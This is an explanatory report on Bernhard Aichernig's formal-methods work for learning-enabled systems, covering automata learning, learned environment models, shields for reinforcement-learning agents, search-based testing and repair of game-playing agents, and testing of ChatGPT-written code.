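# Bernhard Aichernig's arguments for formal methods in trustworthy learning-enabled systems

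## What does Aichernig argue, and where has he said it?

Bernhard Aichernig is professor of formal methods at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) in Austria. Formal methods are mathematically based techniques for specifying, checking and testing computer systems. They were first developed for software that people write by hand. Much of Aichernig's recent work applies them to learning-enabled systems, in which at least one part learned its behaviour from data or experience rather than being programmed. Examples include a car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and a robot that learned to walk by trial and error.

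Aichernig argues that engineers can make learning-enabled systems more dependable by learning an explicit model of how they behave, checking that model, and using it to test the real system systematically. He did most of this research with others, especially colleagues in Graz such as Martin Tappler, Bettina Könighofer and Edi Muškardin.

*Bernhard Aichernig* (2026), a biography from the FM 2026 conference, outlines his career. He earned his diploma, doctorate and habilitation (the qualification for a professorship) at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz). He was on the faculty of the United Nations University in Macao from 2002 to 2006 and on the board of Formal Methods Europe, the association behind the field's main symposium, from 2004 to 2016. From 2020 he led the Dependable Embedded Systems Lab, which TU Graz ran with the research company Silicon Austria Labs. He moved to Linz in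 April 2025 and heads the Institute of Formal Models and Verification there.

### The concepts behind the argument

A specification is a precise statement of what software must or must not do. For the software that controls a car's brakes, it might require brake pressure to rise within a fixed time after the driver presses the pedal. An engineer can try to prove that the software satisfies the specification in every case, which is verification, or look for a case that violates it, which is falsification. Testing is the usual means of falsification. A single failed test shows that there is a fault, but even a thousand passed tests don't rule one out. *Group Aichernig*, the TU Graz web page of his former group, lists model learning under falsification, alongside testing.

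Model checking automatically and exhaustively checks whether a model satisfies a specification. The model here is a simplified description with a finite number of states (pedal up, pedal down, anti-lock system active) and rules for moving between them. The checker works through every state the system can reach, and if the specification fails, it can usually return the sequence of steps that leads to the failure. When a model has too many states for this, statistical model checking, another of Aichernig's research topics, is a fallback. It runs simulations and applies statistics to the results, so its answer is correct only up to some level of confidence, as the organisers of a session on it explain in *Tracks* (2024), the programme of AISoLA, a conference on AI and software.

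Engineers often lack the model they need, for example when the system is a black box, meaning they can study it only through its inputs and outputs. Automata learning infers a finite-state model from observations of the system's behaviour. In this report, "learned model" means this finite-state model. Machine-learning researchers often use the same term for the trained neural network itself, which consists of numerical weights and has no readable list of states.

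The simplest learned model in Aichernig's work is the Mealy machine, in which each input in each state produces one output and leads to one next state. A timed automaton adds clocks to represent deadlines. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds chance. It has a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a function R(s, a, s′) for the reward for that step. For example, on a wet road the action "brake" might lead from "obstacle ahead" to "stopped" with probability 0.98 and to "collision" with probability 0.02.

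Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible in such a process. Formally, the agent should maximise the expected value of the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. The agent chooses each action using its policy, a function from states to actions. It does not know P in advance and learns only from the results of its actions. In deep RL, the policy is encoded in the weights of a neural network, so engineers cannot read it as they could read a table.

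Two other safety techniques are neural network verification and shielding. Verification means proving properties of a trained network from its weights and structure. A shield doesn't change the network, but blocks or replaces the agent's actions when they are unsafe according to a model. Kim Larsen of Aalborg University, who has written papers with Aichernig, also works on shields. In a course abstract for the 2026 Spring School on Engineering Trustworthy Software Systems, Larsen reports that a shield works better when it is in place before the agent starts to learn than when engineers add it afterwards.

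### What he has said in public

Aichernig's most direct public statement dates from December 2020 and is about software in general. *Trust me!* (Kröpfl, 2020), a TU Graz article on dependable technology, quotes his example of a modern car, in which up to 100 microprocessors interact and the ones involved in braking must work when the driver steps on the pedal. He says his lab automates test procedures to make them more efficient, and uses mathematics and logic to prove that software has certain properties. Such proofs, he says, allow software makers to give a guarantee. At present they usually give none, and he thinks people should not accept this, least of all for software in a car. He also wants minimum standards for software, "similar to those we have today in environmental protection."

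That last remark is not about AI regulation. The article's comments on AI come from his colleague Kay Römer, who wants to be sure that a self-driving car has correctly learned to tell a pedestrian from a shadow. Applying the point about guarantees to trained components would take further work, because a proof about a hand-written program follows the logic of its code, and a neural network has weights instead. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can prove much about those weights.

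By 2023 Aichernig's emphasis had moved to testing. On 16 April that year he gave the keynote at ITEQS, a workshop at the software-testing conference ICST in Dublin. In the abstract, *Learning-based Testing of Robustness and Time* (ICST, 2023), he warns that traditional testing can miss subtle errors and corner cases, and proposes generating better test cases with machine learning and automata learning. His case studies were Bluetooth and MQTT (a messaging protocol for connected devices), automotive controllers and web services. These are mostly conventional systems, so the method does not require a neural network.

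A year later, Aichernig explicitly discussed trained systems in a talk at LearnAut (2024), a workshop on learning and automata in Tallinn. He listed autonomous driving and reinforcement learning among the recent applications, and described work in two directions: machine learning that assists automata learning, and automata learning that assists machine learning. The second is the one that bears on trustworthy AI. He also presented AALpy, an open-source library for automata learning that his group wrote in Python so that it would work easily with machine-learning tools. An invited talk with the same title, almost certainly his, followed at the Technical University of Berlin on 2 October 2025, according to JKU's *Learn to Test* (2025). His course at the 2026 spring school covered the same topics and added the extraction of interpretable models from recurrent neural networks, networks that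 process sequences and keep an internal memory from step to step.

When Aichernig took up the chair in Linz, he ended his blog announcement, *New Position at JKU* (2025), with the wish "Let's make systems not only more intelligent — but also more dependable and trustworthy." Two months later, in *Two Open PhD Positions as Graduate Teaching Assistant* (2025), he advertised for doctoral students in specification, verification, falsification and automata learning, and mentioned his role as a key researcher in BilAI (Bilateral Artificial Intelligence).

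BilAI is a large research cluster that the Austrian Science Fund is financing from October 2024 to September 2029. Sepp Hochreiter of JKU heads it, with 46 key researchers at six institutions, according to VCLA's report on the kick-off meeting, *AI made in Austria* (2025). JKU lists Aichernig among the project leaders. JKU's *Cluster of Excellence "Bilateral Artificial Intelligence"* says the aim is to combine symbolic AI, which works with clearly defined logical rules, and sub-symbolic AI such as ChatGPT, which gets its behaviour from training on large datasets. Researchers in formal methods have their own reason to want this. According to the organisers of a session on the subject in AISoLA's *Tracks* (2025), symbolic methods are rigorous but take a lot of modelling effort, while data-driven methods usually perform better but may give unsound results. A finite-state model inferred from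 a neural network fits the programme well, since it is a symbolic object extracted from a sub-symbolic one. That connection is an inference from Aichernig's research topics, and the cluster is far broader than his part in it.

Aichernig has commented on large language models (LLMs) mainly together with Wolfgang Ahrendt of Chalmers University of Technology and Klaus Havelund of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, with whom he organises a yearly conference track on AI-assisted programming. In their 2024 and 2025 calls for papers, they wrote about services such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. In AISoLA's *Tracks* (2026), they write about coding agents and grant that the models have improved considerably in a short time. Their central objection, worded the same in all three years, is that neural systems come without guarantees of producing correct, safe or secure code. A lower error rate does not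 meet this objection, because a guarantee covers every case. They add that even alert users trust computer-generated suggestions too much.

A search of his blog posts, talk abstracts and papers found no statement by Aichernig on catastrophic risk from AI or on the alignment of general-purpose models (whether they pursue the aims their makers intend). In everything cited here, he addresses the narrower question of whether a given system meets a given specification. He also seems never to have written a single essay making the case for his approach to learning-enabled systems, so his reasons have to come from the technical papers.

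### Why test trained agents?

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba, Aichernig and Könighofer, 2022) gives the fullest version of those reasons, in a few paragraphs on related work. It has four authors and does not indicate which of them contributed which idea.

They begin by observing that agents trained by RL solve many complex tasks and often outperform classical controllers, yet safety concerns keep them out of most safety-critical applications. The formal methods community had responded with a growing body of work on verifying trained networks, but the four write that all of these approaches scale poorly and could not yet verify deep neural networks of industrial size. That claim describes the state of the art in 2022 and needs checking against later tools. The paper leaves out another difficulty, which better tools would not remove. A proof about the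 network alone covers how it turns observations into actions, but whether the car hits anything also depends on the road.

Shields are meant to enforce safety at runtime, but they typically require a complete and faithful model of how the environment behaves, which is often not available. Könighofer, one of the four authors who make this criticism, works on shields and presented them as correct by construction in a 2023 talk, *Formal Methods for Trusted AI*. The organisers of a 2024 AISoLA session on trustworthy autonomous systems, none of them an author of the paper, also call well-defined models and specifications the bottleneck of rigorous analysis in practice, describing them as "often non-existent or outdated."

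According to Tappler and colleagues, testing had attracted less attention in RL than verification and runtime enforcement. Most evaluations compared mean and median scores across benchmark tasks. An agent can have an excellent average score and still fail badly in a few rare situations, which are the ones that matter for safety. Other researchers' tools for testing neural networks mostly tested how an autonomous system handles sensor input, especially images. The four wanted to test the whole agent as it acts, changes its surroundings and has to act again.

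They acknowledge several reasons why this is hard. The environment is often not fully known and has an immense number of states, and the policy is opaque. Agent and environment can both behave randomly, so a single run proves little and the tester must repeat each test. Judging performance also requires some idea of how well the best possible policy would do, which nobody knows. Their own method is practicable because it doesn't require anyone to write down a model first. The tester only has to be able to try actions in the environment and see whether a run completed the task, completed part of it or violated safety.

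This is a persuasive argument for more testing, but it does not show that testing is enough. In 2020 Aichernig asked for guarantees, and a test suite cannot give one, because passing it shows only that the tests found no fault. He makes the same concession more openly in his work on AI-written code. In *AI-Assisted Programming with Test-based Refinement*, Aichernig and Havelund (2024) recall that researchers traditionally prove that each step from an abstract program to a concrete one is correct, but they choose to test the steps because people find the proofs hard even with automated tools. Across these papers, a systematic search for errors replaces proof wherever proof would take too much effort.

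### Where learned models come in

The 2022 paper uses search rather than automata learning. The following reconstruction combines several works to show how learned models address the gaps the paper describes. Aichernig has not himself set out the argument in this form.

When a shield lacks a model of the environment, one can be learned from observations. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025) cites two papers Aichernig co-wrote on learning such models. One is on learning MDPs, and the other, written with Könighofer among others, is on learning models of environments that change continuously and partly at random, with an application to testing deep RL agents. Given a learned MDP, a model checker can compute how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state. A tester can then steer the agent towards dangerous states instead of waiting for it to reach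 them by chance. Test results can also be used in further training. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) lists a paper by Tappler, Andrea Pferscher, Aichernig and Könighofer on repairing deep RL policies with data from fuzz testing, which is automated testing with large numbers of varied inputs.

*Automata Learning Meets Shielding*, in the same bibliography, joins the two ideas most directly, because its shield gets its model from automata learning. This approach fits Aichernig's position closely, but he is not an author of the paper. His colleagues wrote it, including Tappler, Könighofer, Muškardin and Larsen.

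The other gap concerns networks too large to verify, and the corresponding approach is to stop reasoning about their weights. In 2022, Muškardin, Aichernig, Ingo Pill and Tappler published a method for learning finite-state models from recurrent neural networks. Because the method relies on observing the network, the network's size matters less than the complexity of its behaviour. A person can inspect the resulting model, and a model checker can search it exhaustively.

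With this approach, safety depends on the learned model rather than the network. A shield needs a complete and faithful model, but automata learning works from a finite number of observations, which alone cannot ensure either property. For example, if the observations never included an icy bend where the brakes fail, the model will not include it either, and the shield will let the car drive on.

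## How can a learned model be checked, and how far can the result be trusted?

The icy bend is missing from the shield's model because nobody observed it. Active automata learning reduces this problem by letting the learning algorithm choose which observations to make next. In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Aichernig supervised, Muškardin (2024) describes the procedure, which goes back to Dana Angluin's algorithm L*. A household oven shows how it works and where it can go wrong.

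### Learning a model of an oven

The oven has two inputs, "toggle door" and "press start", and after each input it either heats or stays off. Its specification is that it must never heat with the door open. The engineers have no access to the control software, but they can try out inputs and reset the oven, which leaves the door closed.

The algorithm begins with output queries. For each query it resets the oven, sends a short sequence of inputs and records the responses. Straight after a reset, "press start" makes the oven heat. After one toggle it does not, so these must be two different states. After two toggles the oven responds as it did after the reset, so the algorithm treats them as one state. L* keeps the results in a table, with a row for each input sequence that leads to a state and a column for each sequence that helps tell states apart. Once every input from a known state leads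 to a row that matches a known state, the algorithm can build a model. The oven's table needs five rows and two columns, and no query is longer than three inputs.

This first model is a hypothesis, a Mealy machine with the states "closed" and "open". Toggling the door switches between them, and "press start" heats the oven only in "closed". The algorithm searches for a counterexample, a sequence to which the oven and the hypothesis respond differently. If it finds one, it identifies the part of the sequence that exposes the error, adds that part to the table as a new column, and sends more queries until it can build a larger hypothesis. The loop ends when the search finds no further counterexample.

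Next, a model checker compares the learned model with the specification. If it finds a sequence of inputs that leads to heating with the door open, the engineers replay that sequence on the real oven. Either the oven heats, which reveals a real fault, or it stays off, which gives them a new counterexample for improving the model.

The two-state model satisfies the specification, so there is no counterexample to replay. However, the real oven heats when someone opens the door for the tenth time after a reset and presses start. Replay can catch false alarms but not faults that are missing from the model.

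### Testing in place of an equivalence check

Two known automata are easy to compare, but when one is a black box, no procedure can determine in general whether they behave the same. Even if the oven and the model agree on every sequence of n inputs, they may differ on a sequence of n + 1.

The exception is a system whose number of states has a known upper limit. For such a system, the W-method generates a finite set of tests that reveals any difference between the model and the system. The tests follow each transition of the model, continue with every possible input sequence up to a certain length, and end with inputs that tell the states apart. A correct model of the faulty oven needs at least 20 states, because it has to count door movements. With the limit set to 20, the W-method would find the fault, but it would need more than 1.5 million tests.

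But the engineers would have to know that limit, and the design documents describe the intended oven, which has two states. If they set the limit to two, the method generates four tests, the oven passes them all, and the model seems to be proved correct. Muškardin notes that such limits come from the specification, while bugs add states to the implementation.

In practice, tools usually run a limited number of tests, often random ones. The shortest sequence that exposes the oven's fault is 19 toggles, the last of which opens the door for the tenth time, followed by one press of start. If both inputs are equally likely at each step, the probability that a random 20-input test is this sequence is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

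If the oven passes 299 such tests, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such tests would fail. The number 299 comes from rounding up ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1. If the true failure rate were above 1%, the chance of 299 passes in a row would be below 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. The engineers' claim is true, since the real failure rate is about 0.0001%, but the model is still wrong.

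The calculation applies to one hypothesis that the engineers fixed before testing. An algorithm that tests several hypotheses in turn has more chances to accept a bad one by luck. Muškardin therefore increases the number of tests with each round t, using the formula (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + t ln 2), where ε is the tolerated failure rate and δ the tolerated probability of being wrong. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993.

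The figure of 1% also depends on how the engineers draw the tests. A random test of 100 inputs would expose the same fault about half the time, since it almost always reaches the tenth opening, and the next input is then as likely to be "press start" as "toggle door". Engineers can also use the hypothesis to guide the tests. One of Muškardin's test generators can be set to choose an input that changes the model's state 80% of the time. For the oven, that mostly means toggling the door, and a 20-input test then exposes the fault about once in 350 attempts. Both changes happen to suit a fault that depends on the number of door movements, and neither would help much if the fault appeared at the thousandth opening. Muškardin warns that statistical guarantees of this kind can create a "false sense of security" when the tests do not match the way people use the system.

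A proof about a learned model holds for the real system only on input sequences where the model and the system agree. Engineers know that the two agree on the sequences they have tested. Agreement on any other sequence is a conjecture, which is better supported when the tests are more varied.

### Scale, abstraction and tools

The learning itself takes fairly little computation. In the worst case, the number of output queries grows roughly with kn², where k is the number of inputs and n the number of states, plus a smaller term for processing counterexamples. Waiting for the real system to respond takes the most time, and most of that waiting usually happens during the search for counterexamples. Muškardin reports that the AALpy library learns a simulated machine with 2,000 states in about a second. Learning a three-state model of a real MQTT system took about 260 seconds.

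Standard algorithms also need a small, finite set of inputs and outputs. A request to connect to an MQTT server can contain any message and any user name, so engineers write a mapper, a component that translates between a few abstract inputs and the many concrete ones. The model cannot include anything that the mapper leaves out. If the oven failed only above a certain room temperature, a model whose only inputs are the door and the start button could not represent that condition. Mistakes in a mapper are hard to find because they may appear only as seemingly random behaviour of the system.

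AALpy began with active learning and now also supports passive learning, which works from recorded data. Benjamin von Berg and Aichernig describe the general framework for this in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*. The algorithm arranges all recorded sequences in a tree, then merges states that seem to behave alike. Users can define in a few lines of code when two states count as alike, and the library can produce deterministic, nondeterministic or probabilistic models.

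That definition determines how far the model generalises beyond the data. If nobody opens the oven door more than nine times in the recordings, the states after zero and eighteen toggles look the same, and any reasonable rule would merge them.

Learning can expose faults even when it doesn't produce a model. Researchers who used AALpy on the text editor Vim expected deterministic behaviour, but the library stopped and returned input sequences that had produced different outputs on different runs. According to Muškardin, they traced at least five bugs this way, and Vim's developers later fixed them.

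### Recurrent networks as subject and as tool

Muškardin reports a close parallel to the invented oven fault in a real recurrent network. The network was trained to classify sequences of zeros and ones by a rule known as Tomita 3, which a five-state automaton can express. It reached 100% accuracy on its training and validation data. Earlier extraction methods had returned exactly the five-state automaton for such networks, as if the networks had learned the rule perfectly.

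Muškardin then tested the network with input sequences that led to a known state of the model, continued at random and ended with inputs that distinguish between states. After 1,428 tests, one sequence produced different results in the network and the five-state model. More counterexamples followed quickly, and the tenth hypothesis had 431 states. An engineer who had stopped at five states would have verified the rule the network was meant to learn instead of the network's actual behavior.

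Across seven such rules, this kind of testing found deviations in every network but one. A network trained on a two-state rule needed a model with at least 46 states, and in the main experiment the Tomita 3 model grew to 3,945 states within the 500-second limit. An automaton of that size is hardly readable for a person, though a model checker can search it. Some networks may have no exact finite-state model, in which case learning would not end on its own and engineers have to stop it and accept an approximation.

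The method also won TAYSIR, a 2023 competition to extract simple models from recurrent networks and transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. In the classification track, five of the eleven networks behaved like automata with two to nine states. Muškardin found no meaningful structure in another network, and longer learning did not make the extracted model more accurate.

Recurrent networks can also do the learning, the other line of work that Aichernig described at LearnAut. In *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks*, Aichernig, König and colleagues (2024) start from a fixed set of recorded sequences and look for the smallest Mealy machine that reproduces them. Their network has to express its memory as a probability distribution over k possible automaton states, whereas an ordinary recurrent network stores its memory as a vector of real numbers with no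 clear states. An extra term in the training objective pushes the distribution towards a single state. After training, the program always takes the most probable state and reads off the transitions.

Since k is usually unknown, the program first arranges the recordings in a tree and uses the number of nodes as an upper limit for k. It then extracts an automaton, removes redundant states and trains again with the smaller number of states, repeating this until it finds no smaller automaton. In the paper's example of a simple server, three recordings give a tree with nine nodes, while the smallest correct automaton has two states.

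Aichernig and colleagues report that they learned the correct minimal automaton in every case they considered, including models of real Bluetooth devices. This result depends on having enough data, because the method guarantees only that the automaton reproduces the recordings. Asking for the smallest automaton doesn't help with rare faults. If the recordings never include the tenth opening of the oven door, the smallest automaton that fits them has two states and is wrong.

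### Models of an agent's environment

Agents trained by RL often act in environments with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, where the same state hardly ever occurs twice. Automata learning cannot merge such observations directly. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin, Aichernig and Könighofer, 2023) presents CASTLE, a method that groups the observations first.

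CASTLE starts with recordings of a trained agent, using 2,500 episodes in each experiment. Where there are many measurements, it reduces them to a few informative ones. It then groups similar states into clusters and learns an MDP in which the clusters serve as observations. A model checker computes the policy most likely to reach the goal according to this MDP. CASTLE tries the policy in the real environment, adds the new data and learns a better model. In four standard control tasks, the final models had between 213 and 1,122 states, compared with 210,000 to 560,000 states in the original recordings.

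The team judged the models by how well the computed policies worked in the simulator. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the policy landed successfully 81% of the time when the researchers helped choose the informative measurements, but only 35% of the time when the reduction was automatic. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum within 100 steps, the figures were 42% and 4%. The abstract describes the models as precise enough to solve the tasks, which is generous for the automatic versions. Success in the task is also an indirect measure of accuracy, because a policy can work well even if many probabilities in the model are inaccurate.

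The 2024 conference version of *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* uses the learned models to test agents, and Muškardin describes the tests in detail. They compare two agents because there is no independent way to know whether a situation is still recoverable. The program picks the ten clusters in which the choice of action matters most. A policy computed from the learned model steers the spacecraft to each cluster, where one of the agents takes over and tries to land.

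The two Lunar Lander agents had almost the same average reward, 280 and 283. Yet their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters, and the agent with the higher average failed more often in all eight. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both agents had perfect average scores, but their failure rates differed in six of ten clusters.

This use of a learned model tolerates some inaccuracy. The program used the weaker, automatic model for Lunar Lander, but this did not invalidate the results because every failure happened in the actual simulator. When the model was too inaccurate to steer the craft to the right cluster, the program counted the run as inconclusive.

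The statistics are less solid because the program checks for a significant difference after each run, up to 8,000 times per cluster, and stops as soon as it finds one. This repeated checking probably raises the rate of false positives well above the stated 5%. Still, within each task all the significant differences point to the same agent, which would rarely happen by chance alone. The method also requires a discrete set of actions, and choosing the measurements by hand took a few hours.

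### Shields built on learned models

A shield is less tolerant of errors in its model. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) used AALpy to learn models for shields and tested the shields on agents that had to cross a grid with slippery tiles and pits.

The agent starts without a shield. After every 1,000 training episodes, the program learns an MDP from all the data collected, keeping only what matters for safety: the type of ground and any pits next to the agent. For each action, it computes the highest possible probability of avoiding a pit over the next two steps. The shield blocks an action if this value is less than 0.95 times the value of the safest action available. Because the threshold is relative, the agent always has at least one allowed action. For example, if the safest action has a 60% chance of avoiding a pit, the shield allows any action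 with a chance of at least 57%.

The experiments covered 24 grids of three types, with 30 repetitions each. In the largest grid with walls, shielded agents reliably found the goal after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents did not do so consistently even after 30,000. In a second type, where the direct route ran close to the pits, shields helped in the larger grids but made little difference in the three smallest. In the third type, they made hardly any difference. Shields helped most when the learned model was much smaller than the grid. In the smallest grids with walls, the model was slightly larger than the grid.

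Tappler and colleagues say that their method cannot enforce absolute safety. The agent has to fall into some pits before the model can represent the danger, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. They also note that the learned model approaches the true MDP only as the data grows without limit, with no guarantee for a finite amount. The probabilities in the model are observed frequencies. In an example from Muškardin, a coffee machine works 90% of the time, but the model's estimate is 6/7, about 86%, because it is based on seven attempts. An error of that size could change whether a shield blocks an action.

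During training, the shield treats actions with unknown effects as harmless, because otherwise the agent could not explore. For the final shield, the team proposes treating any action never tried in a given state as unsafe. A car with such a shield would avoid untried manoeuvres on an icy bend if the model distinguishes ice from dry road. If the abstraction gives both the same label, the shield will allow or block manoeuvres on the icy bend based on what happened on dry ones.

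## What has systematic testing shown about trained agents and AI-written code?

Without a learned model to guide the tests, testers need another way to find situations where an agent is likely to fail. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Aichernig and their co-authors used search to find such situations for agents trained to play Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right, avoiding pits and enemies.

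### Finding the dangerous places in a level

The method first solves the level by depth-first search, without any learning. The search tries one action after another until Mario loses a life, then returns to the latest state with an untried action and continues. Two actions, running right and jumping right, are enough for most levels. The search produces a reference trace, a sequence of actions that completes the level, though not necessarily in the best way.

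The points where the search had to backtrack are also useful. Suppose Mario is running towards a pit. If the search keeps him running, he falls in, and the search backtracks until it reaches a state from which he can jump over the pit. This is called a boundary state, because Mario can still survive, but one wrong action leads to a state where no action can save him.

To test an agent, the program replays the reference trace up to a boundary state and then lets the agent play the next 40 steps. The agent fails the test if Mario loses a life during those steps and passes otherwise. Every agent in the study could take both of the actions used in the reference trace, so it could have survived by continuing the trace. A failure is therefore the agent's mistake, unless randomness in the game caused it.

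Randomness also affects the search, which has to try each action several times in each state to see what can happen. If p is the lowest probability of any possible outcome and c is the desired confidence, the search needs log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) repetitions, rounded up. For c = 0.9 and p = 0.1, that is 22. The same formula gave 299 tests for the oven, with c = 0.95 and p = 0.01. Using the formula requires knowing p, which is rarely possible with a black box. The 90% confidence also applies to only one rare outcome of one action. With ten such independent outcomes, the search has only about a 35% chance of seeing them all.

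The team built two larger test suites around this simple one. The interval suite also hands control to the agent a few steps before and after each boundary state. The action-coverage suite goes back k steps and plays every combination of k actions before the agent takes over. Failures in this suite are harder to interpret, because the forced actions may already have put Mario in a hopeless position.

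### What the tests found

The agents came from a public tutorial and differed in the actions available to them. Although the team trained them for 80,000 episodes, twice as long as the tutorial suggests, every agent failed some tests in every suite. In the simple suite, the "right-complex" agent, which had the most actions, failed about 38% of the time. The "2-moves" agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed about 10% of the time. Agents trained on the game's second level did considerably worse, and at several boundary states even the 2-moves agent failed almost every time.

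These figures come from situations that the search program chose, and an agent playing from the start might rarely get into them. The figures are therefore not accident rates for normal play, but they show that long training had left gaps. The search found those gaps in a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

An agent's reward partly predicts such failures. Across all agents and suites, at four stages of training, failure rate and average reward had a correlation of −0.7, so agents with higher rewards tended to fail less. A correlation of that size accounts for about half of the variation in failure rates. Part of the correlation comes from the reward design, which deducts 25 points for losing a life, five times the most an agent can earn in one step. But among agents with little training, the safest one earned the least.

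Testers have since used this link. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes methods that look for failures where rewards are low, and proposes also using the locations of known failures. This guidance matters most for agents that rarely fail, because random tests seldom find their failures.

The Mario team tried a second reward scheme that penalized losing a life more heavily relative to everything else. After 20,000 episodes, agents trained this way failed more often than the others, with one exception, perhaps because they had learned the game less well.

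### Repairing an agent

Programmers usually fix the bugs they find, but developers of RL agents more often adjust the settings and train again from scratch. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024), Tappler, Pferscher, Aichernig and Könighofer tried to repair the existing agent instead.

To repair the agent, the team needs examples of safe play near the points where it fails, and generates them by fuzzing. Starting from the reference trace, a program repeatedly inserts, removes and replaces actions, and joins the beginning of one trace to the end of another. It favours traces that earn high rewards and reach new states, and keeps the ones that complete the level. The program simulated 5,000 episodes per level.

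From the successful traces, the program selects the steps near each failure, measured in Mario by horizontal position. It mixes them with recordings of the unrepaired agent's play and retrains the network on the mixture. The share of selected steps rises gradually from zero to a half so that the policy doesn't change too abruptly. An extra term in the training objective makes the network score the demonstrated actions higher than the alternatives. The agent then plays another 5,000 episodes, and the team tests it again. If any tests fail, the process repeats with the new failures added to the old ones.

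The team tried this on levels 3 and 4. For comparison, they gave the same starting agents another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training, which did not make them safer on either level.

On level 4, the first round of repair made the agent less safe overall. It fixed most of the original faults, but it changed the policy so much that other tests began to fail. After the second round, only one of the 16 tests still failed, in three of the five runs.

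On level 3, the agents failed almost no tests after the first round, yet their rewards were low. They kept failing at a point in the level that none of the 31 tests covered. The researchers found this point from the episode lengths, added safe examples from nearby and gave them more weight. After a second round, the rewards rose and the failure rate stayed low.

The level 3 result exposes a weakness in the evaluation, which uses the same test suite to find faults and to assess the repair. An agent can improve on those tests without becoming safer in other situations. The team replaced 1% of the agent's actions with random ones during testing, which adds some variety, but the tests still started from the same boundary states. *DreamTest* (2026) identifies a related problem in other work on testing agents, where searches start from known failures and may count them again as new. Its remedy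 is to rerun each case with the final agent and count only new failures. Repaired agents need a similar check, with tests that were not used in the repair.

The team also repaired an agent that had to cross three rooms in a gridworld while avoiding lava. Tappler and colleagues write that the share of failed tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062. The 0.16 is probably a misprint for 0.016, since the scale of their bar chart ends at 0.03 and they describe a standard deviation of 0.013 as exceptionally high, which would be odd beside an average of 0.16. If the starting value was 0.016, the repair removed about 60% of the failures rather than 96%.

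The team lists several reservations. They ran each experiment only five times because the runs took so long. Each Mario run took between 12 hours and three days, according to ICSE's *Artifact for Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). They used only two kinds of environment, so the results may not carry over to others. The method also depends on a randomized search, and it may work less well if the search finds no good demonstrations.

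All five repair runs on a level also started from the same agent, so they show how repeatable the repair is but not how well it would work on a different agent. The team's conclusion that they can "reliably improve safety" is therefore too strong. The experiments show that targeted retraining can fix faults that further ordinary training leaves in place, and that it can introduce new ones in the process.

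### Testing a program written by ChatGPT

Aichernig and Havelund tested a program written by ChatGPT instead of proving it correct. They chose a textbook exercise from Event-B, a formal method in which developers write a simple version of a system, refine it in steps and prove each step correct. The program controls a one-lane bridge between the mainland and an island. Cars may cross in only one direction at a time, and the number of cars on the bridge and island must not exceed a limit d. The textbook develops the controller in four versions. Aichernig and Havelund built the first two, leaving out the traffic lights and sensors.

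The first version leaves out the bridge and has a single number, n, for the cars on the island. The second has three numbers: a for cars on the bridge heading to the island, b for cars on the island and c for cars on the bridge heading back. The two versions correspond if n = a + b + c. To test the refinement, a program picks a random valid state of the second version, works out the matching state of the first, performs the same action in both and checks that they still correspond. The condition it checks is N₁(f(s)) = f(N₂(s)), where s is the detailed state, f converts it to the simple one, and N₁ and N₂ perform the action in the first and second versions.

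For example, if a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, then n = 3. If a car then enters from the mainland, a becomes 2 and n must become 4. If the car on the bridge drives onto the island instead, a becomes 0, b becomes 3 and n must stay 3. A proof would cover every valid state, whereas ScalaCheck, the testing tool they used, generates 100 random cases by default.

Aichernig and Havelund had ChatGPT write the controller in two styles. In the guarded-command style, each action has a condition that must hold before it can happen, and all the code for the action is in one place. This version took 17 prompts. In the object-oriented style, the bridge, island and mainland are separate components that each handle part of a move. This version took 80 prompts. They suggest that spreading a move over several components makes the code harder to check and perhaps harder for ChatGPT to write.

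The comparison is rough because the researchers completed each version only once, and the guarded-command version followed the textbook design down to its variable names. The refinement test for the object-oriented version also took 56 of the 80 prompts, and they still had to correct part of the test by hand.

Both the code and the tests that ChatGPT wrote contained errors, and in one case the errors matched. In an early object-oriented version, the code subtracted a car leaving the island from the island's count without adding it to the mainland's. ChatGPT's test for this move required the number of cars on the mainland to stay the same, so the faulty code would have passed. The researchers noticed the mistake in the test. After ChatGPT corrected it, the code failed the test, and ChatGPT repaired the code from the error message alone.

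Reading the generated code took the two researchers more effort than anything else, partly because ChatGPT did not mark what it had changed. They found the tests easier to understand, and concluded that short, readable specifications are important for judging generated code. This is two experts' impression rather than a measurement, but they did find the disappearing car fault by reading a test, which supports it.

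### AI coding since 2024

Aichernig and Havelund wrote that generating large and complex programs from prompts seemed infeasible, but warned that better models could quickly make research like theirs obsolete. Their view on program size is now out of date. Two years later, Sumner (2026) described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* using Anthropic's model Claude to port Bun, a large toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port covered about 535,000 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

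According to Sumner, who works at Bun's owner, Anthropic, the company's coding tool Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026 and hardly anyone noticed the change. Some outside evidence suggests that the new version is in use. Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release at the time.

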